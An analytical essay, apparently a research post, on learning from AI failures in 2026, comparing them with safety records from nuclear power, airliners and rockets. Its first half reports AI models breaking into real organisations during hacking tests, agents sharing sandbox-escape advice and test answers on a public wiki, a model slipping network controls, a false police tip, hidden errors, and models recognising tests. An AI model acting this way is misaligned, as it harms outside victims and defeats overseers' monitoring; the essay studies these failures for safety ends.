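OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs and began on 23 July. By the next day, the review had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company meant that they did. Neither Anthropic nor the testing company had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

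Only six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of them.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. These results would fit a trend towards better behaviour, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

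In these cases, models did damage in the real world because they misidentified real situations as tests. A model that is bad at distinguishing tests from real use is therefore dangerous, even apart from developers' usual worry that a model will behave well because it detects a test.

Once people started looking, they found more:

- Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, also after a testing company's mistake, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026).
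- Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, mostly by Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports.
- Researchers found 18,000 messages on a public German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had spent six weeks swapping test answers and advice on leaving their sandboxes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).
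- Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and reported four cases, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Nearly all of this happened in training or testing, before any release. Testing a model that can break into computers is already its first use, although testing is usually thought to come before operational experience. A test designed to bring out the model's full ability may be riskier than ordinary work.

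### The August and September pauses

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Eleven days later, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes a journalist's report that Sam Altman attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

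The pause gave OpenAI time to fix a gap in its monitoring. The company had concentrated on monitoring staff use and the main training runs, and had left out some other runs in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were now expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used.

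An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

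| Event | Began | Developer recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | 19–20 July, though one team saw part of it in May |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July |
| OpenAI model's contact with a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

Detection time fell from months to minutes, a clear example of learning from failure. Faster detection also revealed that the automatic shutdown didn't work, which nobody could have discovered while alerts were arriving ten weeks late.

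OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to abandon the model involved and train a new one with better alignment methods. This went further than its response in July, when it restored access to the same model. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model had to pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

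A developer can respond quickly to the incidents it knows about and still be unaware of others. TechSpot also reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

### A shelved model and Anthropic's October report

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

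This is the year's strongest case for testing, because the tests led OpenAI to shelve a model before any customer used it. But OpenAI had learned over the summer to look for exactly this problem. The model strayed from its authorised tasks in October, and a similar one had done so in June. The shelving shows that tests built from experience can protect people from a repeat, but it doesn't show how well they work on a new problem.

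On 9 October, Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in the company's own use (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Some of the sites belonged to the US government, and *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

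One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police marked the tip as spam but objected to waiting two months to learn what had happened. Anthropic had sold Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, since 2025, but had not learned from this long deployment that the model might do this.

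After the summer, Anthropic built a detector that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they run and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October, it also removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

This was a sensible precaution, but as Anthropic had pointed out in July, tests with internet access are more realistic and therefore more informative. A model that never uses the live web during training or testing will first encounter real websites when staff or customers start using it. Developers have made the tests safer by making them less realistic, so the distribution shift at first use is now larger.

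### Which failures were new

Some of the failures of 2026 were of a kind known for years. OpenAI compares the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in to the behavior of a well-known game-playing program from about a decade earlier, which drove a boat in circles to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Other failures seem to have had no precedent in actual use.

| Failure | Known from earlier models? | What was different in 2026 |
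|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a high score | Yes, for at least a decade | Models broke into other organisations' computers to do it |
| Acting without permission | Yes. Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails and took login tokens | Models did it on public and government websites |
| Looking for a way round a restriction | Partly. Earlier models usually gave up | Models kept trying for hours or days, and succeeded |
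| A series of acceptable steps with an unacceptable result | Hardly, because most runs were short | Monitors that judged one action at a time could not see it |
| Unauthorised communication between agents | OpenAI describes no case before May | More than a thousand agents shared a message board |
| Agents adopting one another's goals | OpenAI describes no case before May | Agents joined an attack that had little to do with their own tasks |

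The examples involving emails and login tokens come from a risk report that Anthropic published early in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* summarises the report. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

Known failures can become much rarer. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. But when testers wrote the beginning of the model's response for it, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on an older problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. The same researchers have since described other misbehaviour, such as altering records and hiding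 a change to a program.

The bottom rows of the table matter for the argument about first systems because the behaviour they describe depends on abilities that earlier models lacked, such as working for days or collaborating with other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught models to work in teams. If so, the new ability led directly to the new failure, as expected from the argument's first premise.

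People had foreseen some of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* compares the break-in to the old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them. In both, the AI pursues its assigned task in a way that nobody wanted. Mowshowitz likewise regards OpenAI's July failures as the classic alignment problem, arriving when expected.

Such predictions are valuable, but they cannot replace a failure catalogue. Someone who expected AI to cheat by hacking would still not have known that the agents would leave notes for each other on that particular service, or that a test full of unsolved tasks would trigger this behavior. Engineers need such details to prevent a repeat. Still, the general prediction was enough to justify basic precautions that neither company took. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked every route to the internet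 before the tests began and watched the logs in real time.

### Simulating a release before it happens

Developers would need less experience of failure if their tests resembled real use more closely. OpenAI's most developed attempt at such tests is Deployment Simulation, which it described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026).

The method uses recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI deletes the existing model's last reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders check the new replies for bad behaviour, and OpenAI uses the share they flag to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is out, OpenAI can measure the actual rate and compare it with the forecast.

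The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Before GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers recorded their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour by the model, so they could not adjust them afterwards. They tested the method retrospectively on the older models.

Across all the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For comparison, OpenAI also tried forecasting from its usual set of difficult prompts, and from the previous model's record alone. The simulation was more accurate than both when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half. It correctly forecast whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder.

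That comparison gives a little evidence about how much of one model's record applies to the next. A predecessor's failure rates are a poor guide to its successor's when behaviour changes. Its conversations are more useful, because the developer can run the new model on them. A car maker can't do the equivalent, which would be to send a new car over millions of the journeys that customers took in the old one.

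The method can also reveal failures that the old model never had. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI found that its simulation would have exposed this behavior before release, even though the behavior did not appear in the conversations the simulation started from. This result is based on one example, because OpenAI found no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from that period.

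### Tests that a model can't recognise

Simulated conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as either real use or an evaluation.

| What the model saw | How often it called it an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | Almost 100% |

The last row is alarming because it means that a model inclined to behave well only when observed could do so in practically every traditional test OpenAI tried. The second row shows that developers can largely remove the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI got similar results when it searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or how they might be graded.

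This partly answers Yudkowsky's comparison with the thief who returns ten dollars, because a thief who can't tell a test from ordinary life can't save his good behaviour for tests. But the simulation is convincing because it consists of everyday requests, which give a model little chance to seize anything valuable, just as ordinary life rarely offers a thief a billion dollars. A model waiting for a better opportunity could behave well on all of these requests, real or simulated, without knowing which were which. A test of its loyalty would have to include a valuable opportunity, which might itself reveal that the situation was a test.

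### Whether old conversations can reveal new failures

The first difficulty is rare failures, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If users sent 200 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur about 1,000 times daily. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberate attacks and specialised tests for rare, severe dangers.

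New abilities are a harder problem, because people ask a model for what they think it can do. Suppose a new model can work unattended for a whole day, and it fails badly in 1 in 1,000 of these day-long jobs but never in anything else. If 2% of old conversations included a request for such a job, the simulation would forecast 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. Once customers learned about the ability and asked for it in 20% of conversations, the real rate would be 20 per 100,000. If nobody had asked the old model for a day-long job, the forecast would be zero.

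OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, but this mismatch mattered less than expected in its data. Much of the error came from imperfect simulation, and using the most recent conversations reduced the rest. However, the models in the study were fairly similar chatbots released a few months apart. The finding therefore supports using the method for small improvements within a capability level, but it is weak evidence about how the method would perform after a jump to a new level.

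OpenAI has also adapted the method for agents, starting from 120,000 sessions in which its staff used GPT-5.4, mostly for programming. Because replaying an agent's commands on real computers would be dangerous, a second language model simulates the computers' replies. At first, a program designed to detect the fakes nearly always succeeded. After OpenAI gave the second model more information, such as the original files, the program did no better than chance. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

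Even a perfect imitation of this kind would probably have missed the summer's worst failures. The long-running model spent an hour finding a flaw in a real sandbox, and the agents that reached Hugging Face exploited flaws that nobody knew about. A language model simulating a computer can't reproduce a flaw that no one has discovered. OpenAI's method also mostly examines a single response, while these failures developed over many steps and, in the second case, among many agents. Both failures began in training and testing, when there was no deployment to simulate.

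Testing can therefore replace some experience. It works best for common failures, familiar uses and small upgrades, where a developer has plenty of past use to draw on. For the first system at a new capability level, the most relevant records of use do not exist yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the method, describes similar limits in ordinary safety tests, which cover too little, differ from real use and are easy for models to recognise. The method reduces all of these problems for the kind of work people already give to AI.

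### The shared failure record

Anthropic's discovery shows that a shared record of incidents can help companies find ones they have missed. Anthropic started looking because another company had described something similar, and within two days it found three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

Most of the record is what companies choose to publish. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a new way for staff to report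 problems internally. This may matter as much as the public reporting, given what happened to the warning in May.

Public databases cover more companies in less depth. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both draw mainly on news coverage. They are useful for harms the public can see, such as a car crash or a fraud. They could not have listed OpenAI's message board in May, because no journalist knew about it.

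The law requires developers to report only some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the summer's break-ins, so a developer's duty to report one might depend on how lawyers read that last condition.

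The threshold for catastrophe is high. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice puts it at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Nuclear operators, by contrast, also report near misses, which gives them far more to learn from than if they reported only accidents that killed 50 people.

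The AI record also lacks a reliable count of how much the models ran. Anthropic gave the number of transcripts it searched, but most company reports describe failures without giving the number of tasks that went well. These reports show which failures happened but not how often, so nobody can use them to tell whether a successor is safer.

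## What nuclear power, aircraft and rockets show about new designs

Older industries can supply the failure rates that the AI record lacks, because reactor-years, flights and launches are easy to count. If first systems are especially dangerous, failures should become rarer as operators gain experience and more common again when engineers introduce a new design.

### Regulating reactors before any had failed

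In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Most safety rules come from past accidents, but the AEC had no power plant accidents to learn from. Its staff instead imagined the worst accident they thought could realistically happen, and asked designers to prove that such an accident wouldn't harm the public.

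The hardest of these "design basis accidents" began with the largest pipe in the cooling system suddenly breaking in half. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if water doesn't cover it. The AEC also assumed a power cut and the failure of whichever single pump or generator mattered most. Designers had to include backups for all such equipment and build a containment building that could hold the escaping steam.

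Engineers also borrowed from industries they knew. During the Second World War, DuPont's chemical engineers built the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State. Because the technology was unfamiliar, they relied on their knowledge of chemical plants and put several independent barriers between the workers and the radioactive material (Blandford and May, *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, 2012). This approach, called defence in depth, is useful when a technology has no record of past failures, because a barrier can work even if nobody predicted how the accident would start.

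The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested both ideas. A small relief valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The AEC had prepared for a huge leak from a broken large pipe, but not for a small leak that confused the staff. The containment building still kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

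Early estimates of the danger were also far too low. In late 1971 AEC staff put the chance of major core damage at one in 100 million per reactor-year. Four years later, the first systematic study by US regulators put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000.

Companies were ordering larger reactors before the smaller ones had run for long. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, regulators were unsure about a new, compact type of containment and granted only a conditional licence. Containments of the same type failed at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Decades of normal operation had been weak evidence that they would work, because containment is needed only in a serious accident.

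### Whether reactor operators learned

In *Learning Curve Estimation Techniques for Nuclear Industry*, Vaurio uses nine core-damage accidents at plants that produced electricity to estimate that the accident rate fell from 0.04 to 0.0004 per reactor-year, or from one accident every 25 reactor-years to one every 2,500. The chance that a plant had a serious flaw fell from 10% to 1% as the industry developed.

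*How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and little or no learning from experience. Rose and Sweeting counted only four accidents, and their fuller account, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, explains why they left out five early ones.

| Accident | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Chalk River, Canada, 1952 | The core did not melt |
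| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | The reactor made material for weapons |
| Simi Valley, United States, 1959 | Experimental reactor |
| Monroe, United States, 1966 | Experimental reactor |
| Lucens, Switzerland, 1969 | Experimental reactor, and the core probably did not melt |

A few early accidents have a large effect on the estimated early accident rate because there was so little early experience. By 1963 the world's power reactors had run for only 96 reactor-years. Four accidents in that time would give a rate of about 0.04 per reactor-year, the same as Vaurio's starting rate. Without those four, the early rate would be zero and could not show a decline. The two studies differ much less about later years, since Vaurio's final rate is well within Rose and Sweeting's margin of error.

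The first reactors were experimental, so leaving out experimental reactors is a poor choice for studying first systems, though it makes sense for predicting accidents at today's commercial plants.

Four accidents are too few to reveal a trend, so Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in two longer lists that include lesser events. In the Guardian's list of 16, the rate stayed at about one event per 1,000 reactor-years. In a much longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, it fell from ten per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to four in 2010. That is a modest improvement given that total experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period.

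These lists depend heavily on what people reported. Sovacool's list includes 54 events in the United States, but the rate in other countries would predict about 15. American reactors may have had more accidents, or Americans may have published more of them. If reporting improved over time, the improvement could also have hidden a real fall in accidents. Because little information was public, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) built the *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, which covers about 900 events.

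The same researchers count near misses to avoid relying on a handful of disasters. Ten near misses that each had a 1% chance of ending in core damage count as a tenth of an accident. If they happened over 1,000 reactor-years, the estimated rate is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used this method in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) and found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the accident.

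This is good evidence of learning, though the method relies on incomplete models of how accidents develop. Wheatley and colleagues report that US regulators' models had missed 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010, so operators were still discovering new ways an accident could happen after half a century of nuclear power.

It is harder to tell whether the rate rises again with each new reactor design. The sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that reactors are too few and too varied for anyone to check predictions of their reliability against experience. Airliners provide better evidence because manufacturers build large numbers of nearly identical ones.

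### Four generations of airliner

*A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) divides passenger jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages ending in the last year that Airbus plots for each generation.

| Generation | Entered service | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 (about 1981) |
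| Second | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, warnings of high ground | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

New designs became safer partly because engineers learned from records of earlier failures. Crews of older jets sometimes flew a working aircraft into a mountain. Better navigation displays and ground warnings helped cut the rate of such accidents by 87% between the second and third generations of jets. Fatal losses of control then fell by 91% between the third and fourth.

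These figures don't rule out the possibility that each generation of aircraft was dangerous at first. Airbus begins each curve in the tenth year of service, so a bad first year is averaged with the nine that follow. It also leaves out test flights, when any aircraft is first used. The rates come from different decades, so some of the improvement comes from better training and regulation.

The Airbus A320, the first fourth-generation jet, had fatal crashes in 1988, 1990 and 1992. In the third, near Strasbourg, the crew probably meant to set a gentle angle of descent but selected a steep rate of descent, because the display used similar two-digit numbers for both. The A320's design had removed some old kinds of failure but introduced this new one, and Airbus later changed the display. The Boeing 777, Boeing's first airliner with similar computerised controls, entered service in 1995 and didn't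 lose an aircraft until 2008. A new design can do well from the start, at least when its builders have plenty of related experience.

Downer explains why such success is possible even though no test programme could demonstrate the reliability that airliners need. Manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from aircraft already in service. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how airlines report mechanical problems to the manufacturer, which changes its production and issues bulletins so that owners can alter existing aircraft. A new airliner's predicted reliability is believable mainly because so much of the aircraft resembles earlier ones.

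### The Boeing 737 MAX

The danger of this method is that a small change can affect safety more than everything that stayed the same. US regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate, which let Boeing concentrate on showing that the changed parts were safe.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in this situation. The software acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds. The pilots' manuals did not describe the system.

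In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS again and again. The crew couldn't keep the nose up, and 189 people died. Boeing and the regulator soon identified the software's role. They reminded pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on a permanent fix, but the MAX stayed in service. Just over four months later, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX. US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event.

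Earlier 737s provided excellent evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but none had MCAS. Even the assumption about pilots came from experience with those earlier aircraft, on which a similar fault was easier to recognise. Bishop and colleagues cite the MAX, along with Fukushima, as an example of how badly wrong a thorough safety assessment can be.

The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in its first 22 months, in fewer than a million flights. Two crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but this fatal crash rate was at least 14 times the current average for third-generation aircraft. Airbus classes the MAX as third-generation, along with 737s from the 1980s, so a comparison of generations doesn't show its dangerous start. Such statistics may count an old system as new because it has a new label, or treat a system as familiar when it contains something new.

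### Rockets on their first flights

Rockets show most clearly that new designs fail more often. Between 1980 and March 2002, 14 of the 29 first flights of truly new launch vehicles failed, according to The Space Review. That 48% failure rate is about eight times the average for all launches. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* gives a more recent figure of 45%. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* found a lower rate for brand-new rockets that first flew between 2000 and 2013, with three of ten failing, but the sample is so small that the improvement could have been luck.

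Rockets fail much less often when most of the design is familiar. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) examined the first two flights of new American models from developers with at least five successful launches. It counted older rockets with a new engine or upper stage as new models. Of the 151 flights, 15 failed, or about one in ten. The gap between one in ten and almost one in two suggests that related experience is valuable, though part of the gap may reflect the skill of established companies rather than the familiarity of their designs.

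Cross and Vesely then estimate the risk for an imaginary new rocket with two stages and several engines.

| Successful flights so far | Estimated chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 | 1 in 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 41 |
| 10 | 1 in 75 |

Engineers fix faults between flights, which lowers the risk. The estimated risk also falls after successful flights because a rocket with a serious flaw would probably have failed already. Standard risk models tend to leave out the early danger because they describe a mature rocket, whose builders have already found most of the design and installation errors.

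The researchers also estimate how much using proven parts lowers a new rocket's risk. They treat boosters and upper-stage engines with a good history as though they had already made five flights on the new vehicle, but give no credit for new first-stage engines, software and separation systems. For the imaginary rocket, this lowers the estimated chance of failure on the first flight from 13% to 9%, and the new parts account for most of the remaining risk. Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may also fail in ways nobody has seen before, so even this estimate could be too low.

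A new design can still fail after a successful first flight. The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight in 1981 and brought them home, but NASA lost Challenger on the 25th mission and Columbia on the 113th. Staff had seen both faults, burnt seals and falling foam, do less damage on earlier flights, but the agency didn't act on that experience in time.

### Getting the lesson to the next operator

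In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. Three Mile Island had a reactor from the same company, but its operators never received the warning and made the same mistake.

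Afterwards, regulators required plants to install a direct indicator of whether the valve was open, and operators received better training. The American industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to spread such lessons. Blandford and May praise the institute for keeping its ratings of individual plants confidential while letting others learn from their operating procedures and results. This lets a plant admit to a problem without public embarrassment.

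Thirty-five countries share reports of events at nuclear power plants through an international system, according to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). AI developers have only begun to build a comparable system.

Some experience is never written down. NEA and IAEA found that veteran maintenance workers may depend less on written procedures and compensate for small mistakes in them, while newer workers follow the procedures more closely, including the mistakes. A plant can therefore lose safety knowledge when an experienced worker retires, even if it keeps all its documents.

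Operators also act on some lessons more readily than others. Blandford and May found that operators more often adopted changes that also made plants run better, such as clearer procedures, than changes that cost money immediately to prevent an uncertain disaster. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Le Blayais plant in France. The flood released no radioactivity, but it was a warning for every coastal plant. Before the accident at Fukushima, people had considered the possibility of a very large tsunami there and disregarded it.

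### How far the comparison reaches AI

A predecessor's record covers only what the successor shares with it, and this is the clearest parallel with AI. Experience with earlier models doesn't cover a new model's ability to break into computers, just as experience with earlier 737s didn't cover MCAS. Modified rocket designs also fail less often than entirely new ones, which gives some support to developing AI in small steps.

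But rocket builders can accept failures that AI developers might not survive. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth. If the first critical try with AI were as risky as the first flight of a truly new rocket, humanity would have about even odds of surviving and couldn't try again if it failed. Those odds aren't a forecast for AI, because engineers who can accept losing a rocket have less reason to test every part beforehand. They do show how often competent people get a complicated new machine wrong despite having good theory and extensive ground tests, as the builders of the Mars Observer did.

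Nuclear power and aviation also continued after their worst accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima forced many people from their homes, but engineers elsewhere could inspect their own reactors the next day. Rose and Sweeting's rate implies about three more core melts in 25 years among 443 reactors. People may consider that a terrible harm to accept for electricity, but they would still be alive to reconsider using nuclear power.

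Another difference is that these machines did not behave better when they were being tested. MCAS would have responded to a false sensor reading in a test just as it did on the Lion Air flight, so a realistic trial with an unprepared crew could have exposed the problem. An AI system that recognised a trial might behave well during it, so the trial could miss a problem that would appear in real use.

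The older industries also had more time between designs. Airliner generations arrived eight to sixteen years apart, while Anthropic replaced its leading public model every 55 days on average in 2026. Heavier use partly makes up for the shorter time. The world's airliners made about 35 million flights in 2025, and a popular AI model can complete that many tasks in a day. A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas airlines had to update each 737 MAX separately. But neither advantage makes a difficult investigation much faster, and a developer may have to understand a failure before it knows what to correct.

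American reactor builders in the 1960s came closest to the pace of AI development. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulators' workload grew by about 600% and their staff by about 50%. Companies began building new designs before they had finished the previous ones, so they often learned lessons too late to apply them to the next plant. Regulators spent much of the 1970s ordering changes to reactors already under construction, and by 1976 they had required 64 changes to a single reactor.
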